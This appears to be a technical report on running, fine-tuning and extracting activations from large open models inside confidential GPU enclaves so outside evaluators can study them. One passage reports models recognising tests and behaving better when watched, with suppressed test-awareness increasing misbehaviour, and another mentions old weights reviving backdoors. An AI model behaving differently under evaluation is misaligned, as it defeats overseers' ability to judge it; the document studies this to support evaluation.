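A model that fits on one eight-GPU server needs no network between enclaves, so that server's memory largely determines which models outside researchers can study in confidential mode. Confidential mode uses very little of that memory. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's driver reserves a fixed 700 MB of a B200's 183 GB for some of its own data, or 5.6 GB across eight GPUs.

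The weights take up most of the memory, and most of the rest goes to the KV cache, which stores data about each token so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Vultr, a cloud company, ran the open model GLM-5 on eight B200s. Each GPU held 89.43 GiB of weights and had 64.49 GiB free for the KV cache, enough for 691,392 tokens. That is about 100 KB per token on each GPU, so reserving 700 MB would shrink the cache by about 7,000 tokens, or 1%.

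### Which models fit on one node

Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory. Eight B300s have about 2,290 GB, based on the 267 GiB per GPU visible to Yin and Wang's software. The table compares these totals with the sizes of open models from two Chinese developers, Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi). The GLM sizes are calculated from the parameter count in Z.ai's listing, *GLM-5.1*, which is slightly above the 744 billion that others quote. Willison's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the file sizes of the two K2 models. K3's parameter count comes from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and its file size from Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

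| Model | Parameters | Main format | Weights | Left on eight H200s | Left on eight B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 16-bit | 1,510 GB | Does not fit | 780 GB |
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 8-bit | 750 GB | 370 GB | 1,540 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 8-bit | 1,030 GB | 100 GB | 1,260 GB |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 4-bit | 594 GB | 530 GB | 1,700 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4-bit | 1,561 GB | Does not fit | 730 GB |

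Kimi K2's weights would fit in the full memory of eight H200s, but by default vLLM uses only 90% of it, or 1,015 GB, which is too little. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K2 Instruct*, lists sixteen H200s instead. The four-bit version, Kimi K2 Thinking, runs on eight, and vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking* reports room for 715,072 tokens of cached context. Verma and Drean have run Kimi K2.6, another trillion-parameter model, on four B300s in confidential mode.

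Kimi K3 is too big for eight H200s or eight B200s. Without confidential computing, operators usually add servers, and Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s in four machines. But an enclave on these GPUs can't extend past one server, so running K3 in one requires a server with eight B300s. NVIDIA (2026) tested its own version of K3 on such a server, with up to 32 requests at a time and a context limit of 196,608 tokens, about a fifth of the model's maximum. NVIDIA describes this limit as the setting it tested, so a researcher running fewer requests may be able to use a longer context.

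Developers of closed models mostly don't publish the models' sizes. Moonshot AI's model card compares K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmark scores but doesn't give their parameter counts, and similar scores don't imply similar sizes. Memory capacity still allows an estimate of the largest model that would fit. K3's files average 0.56 bytes per parameter. If the engine used 90% of the memory on eight B300s, the hypothetical three-trillion-parameter model from earlier would leave about 390 GB for everything else at that density. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill that 90% at about two trillion parameters.

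### What four-bit weights change for research

A four-bit model can be either the model its developer deployed or an approximation of it, depending on when the developer compressed it. Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training for K3 from the fine-tuning stage onward, rounding the weights during training so that the model learned to work with rounded weights. Moonshot AI released the weights in four-bit form, so a researcher who loads them into an enclave is studying the model as deployed.

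Hugging Face's *GLM 5.1 NVFP4* says the four-bit version of GLM-5.1, by contrast, was made by rounding the finished model, without training it to adapt to the lower precision. Findings from it need checking against the version people use. For the newer GLM-5.3, that is probably the eight-bit version, since vLLM's *GLM 5.3* says Z.ai now provides this by default and offers the 16-bit weights separately.

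Even K3 is only partly four-bit. Its experts use four bits per weight plus a scale shared by each block of weights, but its attention weights stay at 16 bits, so the files take up 1.56 TB instead of 1.4 TB. NVIDIA's version converts the experts to another four-bit format and cuts most of the attention weights to eight bits. On six benchmarks, its scores differed from the original's by at most 0.8 percentage points, with some higher and some lower.

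That is good evidence that the model kept its general ability. It is weaker evidence that the model is suitable for safety research, because two models can have the same average score and still answer individual prompts differently. A behaviour that appears once in ten thousand prompts would hardly affect a benchmark score. NVIDIA also didn't compare activations, a comparison interpretability researchers would need.

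The same files can also produce slightly different activations on different GPUs. Moonshot AI designed K3 to use eight-bit activations. Hopper GPUs lack hardware for four-bit arithmetic, so on its H100s Hyperstack used a GPU function that expands each block of weights during the multiplication and combines it with 16-bit activations. A researcher who wants to reproduce exactly what a company's customers get should therefore ask which weights, GPUs and inference software the company uses.

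### Loading the weights

Before an experiment can start, the weights must be copied from disk to the confidential VM's memory and then to the GPUs. Yin and Wang timed this for GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights take up 59 GiB (63 GB), on one B300 in confidential mode.

| Method | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's default loader | 287 s | 0.2 GB/s |
| Default loader with eight threads | 57 s | 1.1 GB/s |
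| fastsafetensors, a faster loader | 36 s | 1.7 GB/s |
| Eight CUDA contexts, kept open | 20 s | 3.2 GB/s |
| Eight contexts, opened in advance and closed afterwards | 8.4 s | 7.6 GB/s |

The default loader took 287 seconds because it reads, unpacks and copies the weights one piece after another. Encryption alone can't explain that time, since even a single context can copy 11 GB/s to a B300 in confidential mode, and at that rate 63 GB should take about six seconds. The loader also took almost exactly as long on the slower RTX Pro 6000.

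Yin and Wang's loader divides the files among eight contexts, which copy in parallel, and then assembles the model inside the GPU. Opening and closing the contexts takes about nine seconds, so a version that opened new ones for each of the 15 files still took 254 seconds. Keeping them open between files cut this to 20 seconds. The last improvement came from opening them before loading began and closing them in the background afterwards.

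Yin and Wang call the difference a 34-fold slowdown and attribute it to the encrypted path, but they give no loading times with confidential mode off. The figure therefore measures how much a better loader helps and can't show how much confidential mode slows loading.

Kimi K3 has about 25 times as much data, but it can be split across eight GPUs. Each GPU would receive about 195 GB over its own encrypted path, which would take about 20 seconds at 10 GB/s. At the default loader's speed, it would take about 15 minutes if all eight GPUs loaded at once, and nearly two hours if they loaded one at a time.

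With a good loader, the disk becomes the slowest stage. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured read speeds in ordinary and confidential VMs on an AMD machine. The times below are for reading K3's 1,561 GB at those speeds.

| Disk protection | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41 GB/s, 1.9 min | 6.56 GB/s, 4.0 min |
| LUKS encryption | 10.33 GB/s, 2.5 min | 4.10 GB/s, 6.3 min |
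| LUKS with tamper detection | 5.94 GB/s, 4.4 min | 4.11 GB/s, 6.3 min |
| dm-verity (tamper detection only) | 3.42 GB/s, 7.6 min | 2.53 GB/s, 10.3 min |

A model owner needs at least LUKS, because dm-verity checks the data but doesn't encrypt it. Adding tamper detection to LUKS barely reduces speed in a confidential VM, where bounce buffers are already the limit. Sommer and colleagues' storage system, CVM-Store, decrypts data while more is still arriving and avoids some copying. At its top speed, it would read K3 in about two minutes.

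Encryption and tamper detection don't stop an operator from restoring an old copy of the disk, which would still decrypt correctly and pass the tamper check. Sommer and colleagues warn that old weights could bring back known weaknesses such as backdoors. In an evaluation, the researcher might unknowingly test the wrong version of the model. Comparing a hash of the weights with one from the owner would catch this, but one CPU core in a confidential VM hashes only about 1 GB/s with SHA-256, so K3 would take 26 minutes. Hashing its 96 files on many cores at once would be much faster.

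The engine also needs time to start. Hyperstack's server was ready eleven minutes after launch, including 5.3 minutes to load the weights. Most of the rest went on connecting the GPUs, allocating memory and preparing the engine. NVIDIA's took about 18 minutes to start on eight B300s with fastsafetensors, and much longer with the default loader. Neither test appears to have used confidential mode. With a slower disk and slower kernel launches, K3 would probably take 20 to 30 minutes to start in confidential mode. A researcher who restarted it four times a day could lose up to two hours a day.

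Keeping a second copy of the weights in main memory would avoid reading them from disk on later restarts. Older enclaves, such as those using Intel's SGX, were too small for this. According to *OTRO* (2026), confidential VMs have no such fixed limit and can use several terabytes. Yin and Wang's B300 server has 3,072 GB of main memory, nearly twice the size of K3. The copy would survive a restart of the engine but not of the VM, so it wouldn't help when a change to the measured software requires a new VM.

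Loading times matter more for someone who compares several models on the same GPUs. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly switched between models on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode cut throughput by 31 to 41%, mainly because of encrypted loading. An evaluator can avoid most of this loss by running every prompt on one model before loading the next.

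### Moving data to the CPU to save GPU memory

When a model almost fits in GPU memory, engineers often keep some of its weights in main memory and copy them to the GPU as needed. This technique, called offloading, caused the throughput loss of up to 88% in the *PipeLLM* tests. A 132 GB model ran on a single 80 GB H100, and the engine transferred data over the CPU-GPU link at only about 6 GB/s in confidential mode, compared with about 64 GB/s normally.

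Suppose a researcher runs the eight-bit Kimi K2 on eight H200s and moves 100 GB of weights to main memory to make room for cached context. With many concurrent requests, each step would probably use nearly all of the model's experts, so the whole 100 GB would have to be copied to the GPUs at every step. This would take 1.25 seconds at 10 GB/s per GPU, compared with about 0.23 seconds at the normal 55 GB/s. A single request would be less affected because K2 uses only about 3% of its parameters for each token. Copying that share of the offloaded weights would take roughly 40 milliseconds per token instead of 7, which is still slow.

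PipeLLM reduces the loss by predicting which data the GPU will need next and encrypting it early. The data has to arrive in the order of its encryption counter, so a wrong prediction can force the CPU to encrypt later pieces again. The loss stayed below 19.6% in tests, but these used older models that read their layers in a fixed order. A mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts as it runs (K3 picks 16 of 896 for each token), which makes the next piece much harder to predict.

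Engines also offload cached context, for example when a user pauses a long conversation. Yin and Wang tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a B300, restoring 1.1 GiB of context for each request. Confidential computing raised the time to first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Slower copying should account for only about 80 of the extra 530 milliseconds. Yin and Wang attribute most of the delay to the restored context and the engine's routine copies competing for the same encrypted channel.

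Turning off overlapped scheduling cut the time to 413 milliseconds, only 8 more than in normal operation. The slower copy alone should add more than that, so this single result may be better than other setups would achieve.

For a larger model, the delay could still be acceptable if it happens only once per message. At GLM-5's 100 KB per token, a 100,000-token conversation has 10 GB of cached context on each GPU, which would take about one second to restore in confidential mode and 0.2 seconds normally. Offloading becomes a serious problem when an engine does it constantly because it has accepted more requests than fit in GPU memory.

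Asad and Grunseid advise keeping both weights and cached context on the GPU. If some offloading is unavoidable, the engine can limit what it offloads. Yin and Wang changed vLLM on an RTX Pro 6000 to save only context that had appeared at least twice. This cut the amount moved to the CPU from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 MB, and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

Another option is to use the GPUs' memory more efficiently. When vLLM splits Kimi K2 Thinking across eight GPUs by tensor parallelism, each GPU keeps its own copy of the cached context. vLLM's decode context parallelism setting divides the context among them instead, which raised the capacity on eight H200s from 715,072 tokens to 5,721,088 and, in vLLM's test, increased throughput by 43%. The GPUs have to exchange more data, but they do so over NVLink rather than the encrypted path to the CPU, so this is probably the better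 way to fit long conversations into one enclave.

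## Fine-tuning and training inside an enclave

Training a model takes far more memory than running it, so one server can run some models that it cannot fully train. Training has an advantage in confidential mode, because each step requires a lot of GPU arithmetic, which confidential mode barely slows.

### One training step

A training run repeats the same steps many times:

1. The CPU sends the GPUs a batch of training examples.
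2. In the forward pass, the model predicts each token, and the program computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were.
3. The backward pass works out a gradient for each weight being trained. It takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
4. The GPUs combine their gradients so that they all make the same update.
5. The optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

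The batch is only text, so encrypting it takes little time. The delays come mainly from exchanges between GPUs and from kernel launches, of which Verma and Drean count hundreds to thousands per step. In data parallelism, where every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples, the main exchange combines the gradients. Its size depends on the number of weights, not the number of examples, so a larger batch spreads the same exchange over more computation. Tensor parallelism also needs exchanges in every layer, and these grow with the batch.

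Saving a checkpoint is also slower. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint that training can resume from takes up about 840 GB. Eight GPUs could send that to the CPU in about 10 seconds at 10 GB/s each, but writing it to an encrypted disk at 4 GB/s would take three and a half minutes.

### Why a trillion-parameter model needs LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the usual rule for the memory this takes, which is 16 bytes per parameter with the Adam optimizer. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this rule and divides the 16 bytes into 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. Activations need additional memory.

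LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula. For each weight matrix *W*, the model uses

*W′* = *W* + *γBA*

where *γ* is a constant and *A* and *B* are two thin matrices. If *W* is 10,000 by 10,000, it has 100 million weights. With a rank of 32, *A* is 32 by 10,000 and *B* is 10,000 by 32, so the adapter has 640,000 weights, or 0.64% as many. Only these need gradients and optimizer records.

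The table below compares the two methods for a trillion-parameter model. The LoRA column assumes an adapter with 1% as many weights as the model and uses the 594 GB of four-bit weights in Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Held in GPU memory | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 TB | 0.59 TB |
| Adapter weights | None | 0.02 TB |
| Gradients | 2 TB | 0.02 TB |
| More precise copy of the trained weights | 4 TB | 0.04 TB |
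| Adam's running averages | 8 TB | 0.08 TB |
| Total before activations | 16 TB | 0.75 TB |

A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 TB of GPU memory, so full fine-tuning would need at least seven such servers. LoRA fits on one, and even on eight H200s, which have 1.13 TB in total. Training a few whole layers and freezing the rest would also fit on one B300 server if those layers held no more than about 5% of the weights.

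Storing the training state at lower precision does not change this much. *M+Adam* (2026), which proposes an optimizer for low-precision weights, counts 9 or 10 bytes per parameter. This model would still need at least 9 TB, or four B300 servers. One such server could hold the training state of a model with about 140 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 250 billion at 9 bytes, with no room left for activations either way.

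The usual way around this limit is to keep the optimizer state in main memory. For a 200-billion-parameter model, the GPUs would hold 0.8 TB of weights and gradients, while main memory would hold the other 2.4 TB and the CPU would do the updates. At every step, each of the eight GPUs would send 50 GB of gradients and receive 50 GB of new weights, which would take about 10 seconds in confidential mode and 2 seconds normally. In the *PipeLLM* tests, LoRA runs that moved data between one H100 and main memory lost 36.2% of their throughput on a 30-billion-parameter model and 14.0% on a 13-billion-parameter model, which moved less data. For a trillion parameters, the optimizer state alone would take 12 TB, four times the main memory of Yin and Wang's B300 server.

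Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA learned just as well from small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapter covered all the layers. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. It fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, as in pretraining. The models tested were much smaller than Kimi K2, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive for a trillion-parameter model.

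### What the measurements found

Four groups have published figures on how much confidential computing slows training on several GPUs. They measured very different things.

Workshop Labs trained Kimi K2 Thinking on a single node in Silo, its enclave system. It estimated that confidential mode added 11 minutes to a two-hour run. That figure is extrapolated from short runs, so it may leave out occasional delays such as saving copies of the model. Given the memory rule, the training must have used LoRA or something similar. Verma and Drean say that the GPUs were Hoppers.

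In their own tests, Verma and Drean compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on two models, using NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel software. They ran each test once per mode and took the median speed after a warm-up, usually over 80 to 100 steps.

Asad and Grunseid trained two of their own models on eight B200s with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large-scale training. One was a dense model with 41 billion parameters and the other a mixture of experts with about 43 billion.

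The highest overhead figures come from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They tested six older models, from image classifiers to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. On four GPUs, a training step with encryption took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. On eight GPUs, GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long.

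The table converts the main results to the same two units.

| Source | Model and method | GPUs | Added time per step | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop Labs | Kimi K2 Thinking, probably LoRA | One Hopper node | About 9% | About 8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 43B mixture of experts | Eight B200s | 11% | 10% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 13% | 12% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 41B dense, FP8 | Eight B200s | 24% | 19% |
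| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, full | Eight H200s | 22% | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, full | Eight B300s | 27% | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | Eight B300s | 42% | 29.7% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | Eight H200s | 48% | 32.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, tuned | Four, emulated encryption | 203% | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, default | Four, emulated encryption | 4,060% | 98% |

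### Why the 41-fold slowdown does not apply to current hardware

Verma and Drean describe the only earlier study of several Hopper GPUs, apparently the one by Lee and colleagues, as using "emulated drivers". The paper largely supports this description. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that could train on several GPUs in one confidential VM, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU functions to encrypt, decrypt and check every message between GPUs. "Emulated encryption" would be more exact, since they imitated only that part of the driver's job.

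In a check against a real H100 in confidential mode, the code's training times differed by 1.3% on average for the language models and by up to 16% for the image classifiers. But the check used a single GPU, with no other GPU to exchange gradients with, so it mostly covered the path from the CPU. It did not test encryption between GPUs, which caused nearly all the slowdown.

In the emulation, the GPU's ordinary processors had to encrypt NVLink traffic, which took time away from training. NVIDIA's products don't work this way. Protected PCIe on Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, and Blackwell encrypts it with dedicated circuits.

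The workload increased the encryption overhead. Each GPU trained GPT-2-XL on one example at a time, the least possible work per exchange, and PyTorch, the training software, split the gradients into 142 separate all-reduces per step. With four GPUs, each step required 1,704 encryption and decryption operations. Splitting gradients normally makes sense because the GPUs can exchange one piece while they compute the next. Without encryption, the exchanges took up at most 2.6% of the run.

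Measurements on real GPUs suggest a far smaller slowdown. A ring all-reduce among four GPUs has six stages. If each stage of all 142 all-reduces took 15 microseconds longer, the top of the range that Verma and Drean measured, the total would be about 13 milliseconds per step. Lee and colleagues' unencrypted steps took 200 to 800 milliseconds on two GPUs, so this would lengthen each step by a few percent. Slower kernel launches would add more, especially with such small batches, but none of the later measurements suggest a 41-fold slowdown.

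They raised the amount of gradient data that PyTorch collects before each exchange, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9 and the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6-fold to 3.03-fold. Each exchange on real hardware also has a fixed delay, so fewer, larger exchanges should probably help there too, although by much less.

### Why LoRA loses more than full fine-tuning

LoRA lost about one and a half times as much throughput as full fine-tuning in Verma and Drean's tests. They attribute this to a roughly fixed delay per step. LoRA does less arithmetic, so the same delay takes up a larger share of its time.

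A rough calculation supports this for Llama. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. If a normal full step takes 10 seconds and a normal LoRA step on the same batch takes 6.7, confidential mode would add almost the same delay to each: 2.7 seconds to the full step and 2.8 to the LoRA step. For Gemma, with the same assumed step times, the added delays would be 2.2 and 3.2 seconds, so LoRA seems to add some delay of its own. This likely comes from the adapter's extra multiplications, which are small but need their own kernel launches. The two recipes may also have used different batch sizes, which would change these numbers.

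LoRA can still finish sooner. In this example, a LoRA step takes about 9.5 to 9.9 seconds in confidential mode, while a full fine-tuning step takes 12.2 to 12.7.

Putting more text into each step can help hide the overhead, but Thinking Machines found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the adapter's rank doesn't help. A researcher who enlarges the batch should therefore check that the model still learns as well from each example.

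### The remaining differences

Asad and Grunseid's tuned runs lost only about half as much as Verma and Drean's full fine-tuning, perhaps partly because they did more work per step. The 41-billion-parameter model took 13.95 seconds per step without confidential mode, and its arithmetic speed implies a batch of roughly 280,000 tokens. The name of Verma and Drean's Llama recipe refers to SQuAD, a collection of short reading-comprehension questions, so their steps may have been much smaller. Step length can't fully explain the difference, though, because the mixture-of-experts model took 2.16 seconds per step and lost even less. Megatron's more careful scheduling probably also helped.

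Asad and Grunseid's own figures cast doubt on their claim that their entire loss comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs and is a hardware floor. In their separate NVLink test, encryption made each all-reduce take 19% longer. For that to lengthen a whole step by 13%, the GPUs would have to spend about 70% of the step waiting for exchanges. That test used four GPUs, and losing multicast may slow exchanges more on eight. But slower kernel launches could also account for part of the loss, in which case better software could recover some of it.

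Their explanation of the FP8 result has a similar problem. FP8 is an eight-bit number format that should speed up arithmetic, and they argue that shorter steps made the encrypted exchanges a larger share of the total. But even without confidential mode, FP8 steps took longer than 16-bit steps, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95. Confidential mode then added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 steps and 1.85 to the 16-bit steps, though encrypting the same traffic should take about as long in either format. FP8 training needs many small extra operations to keep numbers within the format's narrow range, and launching them is a more plausible cause of the larger slowdown. Their advice to use 16-bit training in confidential mode is still sound, since it was faster in both modes.

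Workshop Labs' 9% is harder to explain because it is far below Verma and Drean's 42 to 48% for LoRA. The GPU generation can't explain the gap, since the 48% also comes from Hopper GPUs. A trillion-parameter model probably takes longer per step, which would hide more of the delay. Planning for the higher figures would be prudent until someone publishes a full-length run.

### What fits on one node

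Fine-tuning on one node remains practical even at the higher overheads. At 48% added time, a two-hour LoRA run takes just under three hours, so an evaluator with one week of access could complete dozens of runs.

This covers much of the fine-tuning that safety researchers want to do. In capability elicitation, an evaluator trains a model on examples of a task to find out whether it has an ability that prompting did not reveal. Safety fine-tuning trains a model to behave better, for example by refusing dangerous requests, and researchers may also want to test how easily further training undoes it. These jobs often need only small or medium-sized datasets, for which LoRA works well.

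Larger models leave less GPU memory for fine-tuning. Kimi K3's weights would leave about 730 GB free on eight B300s. An adapter with 1% as many weights as the model would need 450 GB of that, leaving about 280 GB for activations. A lower-rank adapter would need less memory, but nobody has reported fine-tuning a model this large in an enclave. Phala's *Private Training* advertises LoRA, reinforcement learning and continued pretraining in enclaves, but gives no speeds. Its largest example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a four-bit form of LoRA on four H200s.

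### Reinforcement learning

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers requires running the model, so the slowdowns from running a model in confidential mode apply here too. A lab that uses an unpatched inference engine could lose more time to confidential mode while generating answers than while training.

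With LoRA, a small version of this should fit on one node. If the software supports it, the inference engine and the training program could share one frozen copy of the weights, and only the adapter would change. Thinking Machines' result at rank 1 suggests that such a run could teach the model as much as full training would, at least when each answer receives a single score.

Full training is far more demanding. Software for it exists outside enclaves, even for the largest open models. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced a reinforcement learning system for K3 on the day of the model's release. But by the 16-byte rule, K3's full training state would take up about 45 TB, the memory of twenty B300 servers. After each update, sending the new weights to the servers that generate answers would take about 20 seconds per server, compared with less than a second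 for a LoRA adapter.

### Training across many machines

Full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model would need several linked enclaves, and its speed would depend on how the engineers divided the work. The estimates below assume that one copy of the model occupies eight B300 servers and that bandwidth is 10 GB/s per GPU in confidential mode and 50 GB/s over a direct network. The pipeline row assumes a batch of 100,000 tokens and 10,000 two-byte activations per token.

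| What crosses between servers | Data sent per GPU at each step | Direct network | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and their gradients, in a pipeline | 0.5 GB | 0.01 s | 0.05 s |
| Weights and gradients, when every server fetches the layers it lacks | 660 GB | 13 s | 66 s |
| Gradients, when many copies of the model train together | 62 GB | 1.2 s | 6 s |

Pipeline parallelism would send so little data between servers that the encrypted connection need not rule out full fine-tuning. The obstacle is that nobody has yet demonstrated a training run across linked GPU enclaves, let alone one that keeps all eight servers busy.

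Pretraining needs many copies of the model working at once, so it would also incur the delay in the last row. Developers add GPUs to make each step short, and six seconds of copying would be a large part of a short step. Pretraining also needs far more GPUs than any present enclave contains. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026) describes a test on a 671-billion-parameter model that used 1,024 GPUs, 128 times as many as the largest Hopper or Blackwell enclave. Even if Vera Rubin racks work as 72-GPU enclaves, that test would need fifteen of them, connected by a network.

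## Reading and storing a model's activations inside an enclave

Interpretability research usually leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it needs much less memory than full training. This makes it feasible to study a model such as GLM-5.1, which fits on one server. The difficulties are running the researcher's code partway through the model's computation without slowing it badly, and storing the activations that the code records.

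Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) explains why outside evaluators want access to a model's activations. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, but its activations showed unspoken awareness in 6.5%. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Evaluators who see only the model's text can't run either experiment.

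In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), two authors from Tinfoil describe a test harness proposed by Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. It offers four kinds of access:

- Activations, usually from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.
- Steering, which changes activations during a run.
- Expert routing, the record of which experts a mixture-of-experts model chose for each token.
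- Input gradients, which measure how much each part of the prompt influenced the output.

Inference engines such as vLLM run only the forward pass, so a researcher who wants gradients has to load the model into a program that can also run the backward pass. The other three can work in an inference engine if it lets outside code run between layers.

### How a hook copies activations out

A hook is a small function that a researcher attaches to one part of a model. PyTorch, the software in which developers write most models, calls the hook whenever that part finishes and hands it the result. The UK AI Security Institute's tool vLLM-Lens adds hooks to vLLM. Its documentation, Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, describes roughly this sequence:

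1. The researcher sends a prompt with a list of layers to record.
2. vLLM processes the prompt together with other requests, as one large array with a row for each token.
3. When a listed layer finishes, the hook works out which rows belong to the researcher's request and copies them to main memory.
4. The tool compresses the copies without losing any information and returns them with the model's answer.

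To steer the model, the hook adds a vector to those rows instead of copying them. The compression in the last step saves main memory but does not reduce traffic on the encrypted path, because the data has already crossed it.

A hook can also read the wrong numbers without causing an error. Khatri (2026) gives an example from vLLM's version of Llama in *Undercurrent*, a tool for running probes on live requests. Each layer returns two arrays, and the next layer adds them to get the residual stream. A simple hook that takes only the first array gets the output of the layer's last block instead, and the error is about as large as the values themselves. Khatri checks for this by running the same small model in a second engine and comparing the activations. A researcher could do this on an open model before using any enclave time.

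The larger problem is that hooks slow the model down. A CUDA graph records only the GPU's work, so the Python code in a hook doesn't run when the CPU replays the graph. vLLM-Lens and Undercurrent therefore require vLLM to run the whole model in eager mode, without CUDA graphs, even if the researcher wants activations from only one layer. Verma and Drean say that using eager mode is the mistake that hurts performance most in confidential mode.

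### How much data a model produces

The size of a set of activations is

bytes = layers × tokens × width × bytes per number

where the width is how many numbers each layer passes on for each token. The formula covers one recording point per layer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) records three, after the attention block, the feed-forward block and the whole layer, which triples the total.

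According to NVIDIA's *GLM-5 / GLM-5.1 (MoE + DSA)*, GLM-5.1 has 78 layers and a width of 6,144. Storing the residual stream at every layer, at two bytes per number, takes 78 × 6,144 × 2 = 958,464 bytes per token, or about 0.96 MB. Llama 3.1 405B, an older dense model, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so it needs 4.1 MB per token although it has only about half as many parameters. Most of GLM-5.1's parameters are in its experts, and adding experts doesn't widen the residual stream.

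The table shows what a million tokens would require if data leaves one GPU at 10 GB/s, the speed measured for large copies into the GPU. The assumed disk speed is 4.1 GB/s, which Sommer and colleagues measured when reading from an encrypted disk in a confidential VM. Writing may be slower.

| What the researcher keeps | Per token | Per million tokens | Time to leave the GPU | Time to write to disk |
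|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, expert choices | 600 bytes | 0.6 GB | 0.06 s | 0.15 s |
| GLM-5.1, one layer | 12 KB | 12 GB | 1.2 s | 3 s |
| GLM-5.1, all layers | 0.96 MB | 0.96 TB | 1.6 min | 3.9 min |
| GLM-5.1, all layers, three points in each | 2.9 MB | 2.9 TB | 4.8 min | 12 min |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all layers | 4.1 MB | 4.1 TB | 6.9 min | 17 min |

Expert choices take so little space because GLM-5.1 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts in each of 75 layers, and one byte is enough to identify an expert.

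Activations kept in GPU memory fill it quickly. The eight-bit version of GLM-5.1 leaves about 370 GB free on eight H200s, or 46 GB on each. Under tensor parallelism all eight GPUs hold the same residual stream, so vLLM-Lens records it on only one of them. Even with no space set aside for the KV cache, that GPU's 46 GB would hold activations from all the layers for about 48,000 tokens, which a single long document could use up.

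The encrypted path can keep up while the model writes answers but can fall behind while it reads prompts. At 10 GB/s, one GPU can send the activations from all of GLM-5.1's layers for about 10,400 tokens per second. Models of this kind write answers more slowly than that. The MiniMax model described earlier wrote about 2,500 tokens per second on eight B200s with 32 requests, and at that speed GLM-5.1 would produce 2.4 GB/s of activations. Reading prompts is much faster. At 20,000 tokens per second, GLM-5.1 would produce 19 GB/s, and the GPU would spend about half its time waiting to send data. Every GPU has the same residual stream, so a tool could remove most of the waiting by having each GPU send a different eighth of the layers over its own path.

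When activations are copied out of the GPU, the number of copies can matter more than their size. Recording all 78 layers while the model writes one answer takes only 12 KB per layer for each token. Yin and Wang measured about 40 microseconds for a tiny copy out of a B300 in confidential mode, so 78 separate copies would take at least 3.1 milliseconds per token. Gathering the same data in GPU memory and sending it in one copy would take about 0.14 milliseconds.

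### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attention patterns

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property in a model's activations. Training one takes very little data. Khatri trained probes on GPT-2 to recognise toxic comments, using only the last-token activations from 2,000 comments. Probes on five layers ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 82 to 85% of the time. The same experiment on one layer of GLM-5.1 would produce 25 MB of activations, which would cross the encrypted path in a few milliseconds.

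Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more activation data, because researchers often use billions of tokens. One layer of GLM-5.1 produces 12.3 TB per billion tokens. Copying that out of the GPU would take about 20 minutes, and writing it to disk would take about 50. Both are short compared with the 14 hours GLM-5.1 would need to process a billion tokens at 20,000 per second. It is harder to give the confidential VM a disk large enough to hold the 12.3 TB. Storing activations from all 78 layers would take 958 TB.

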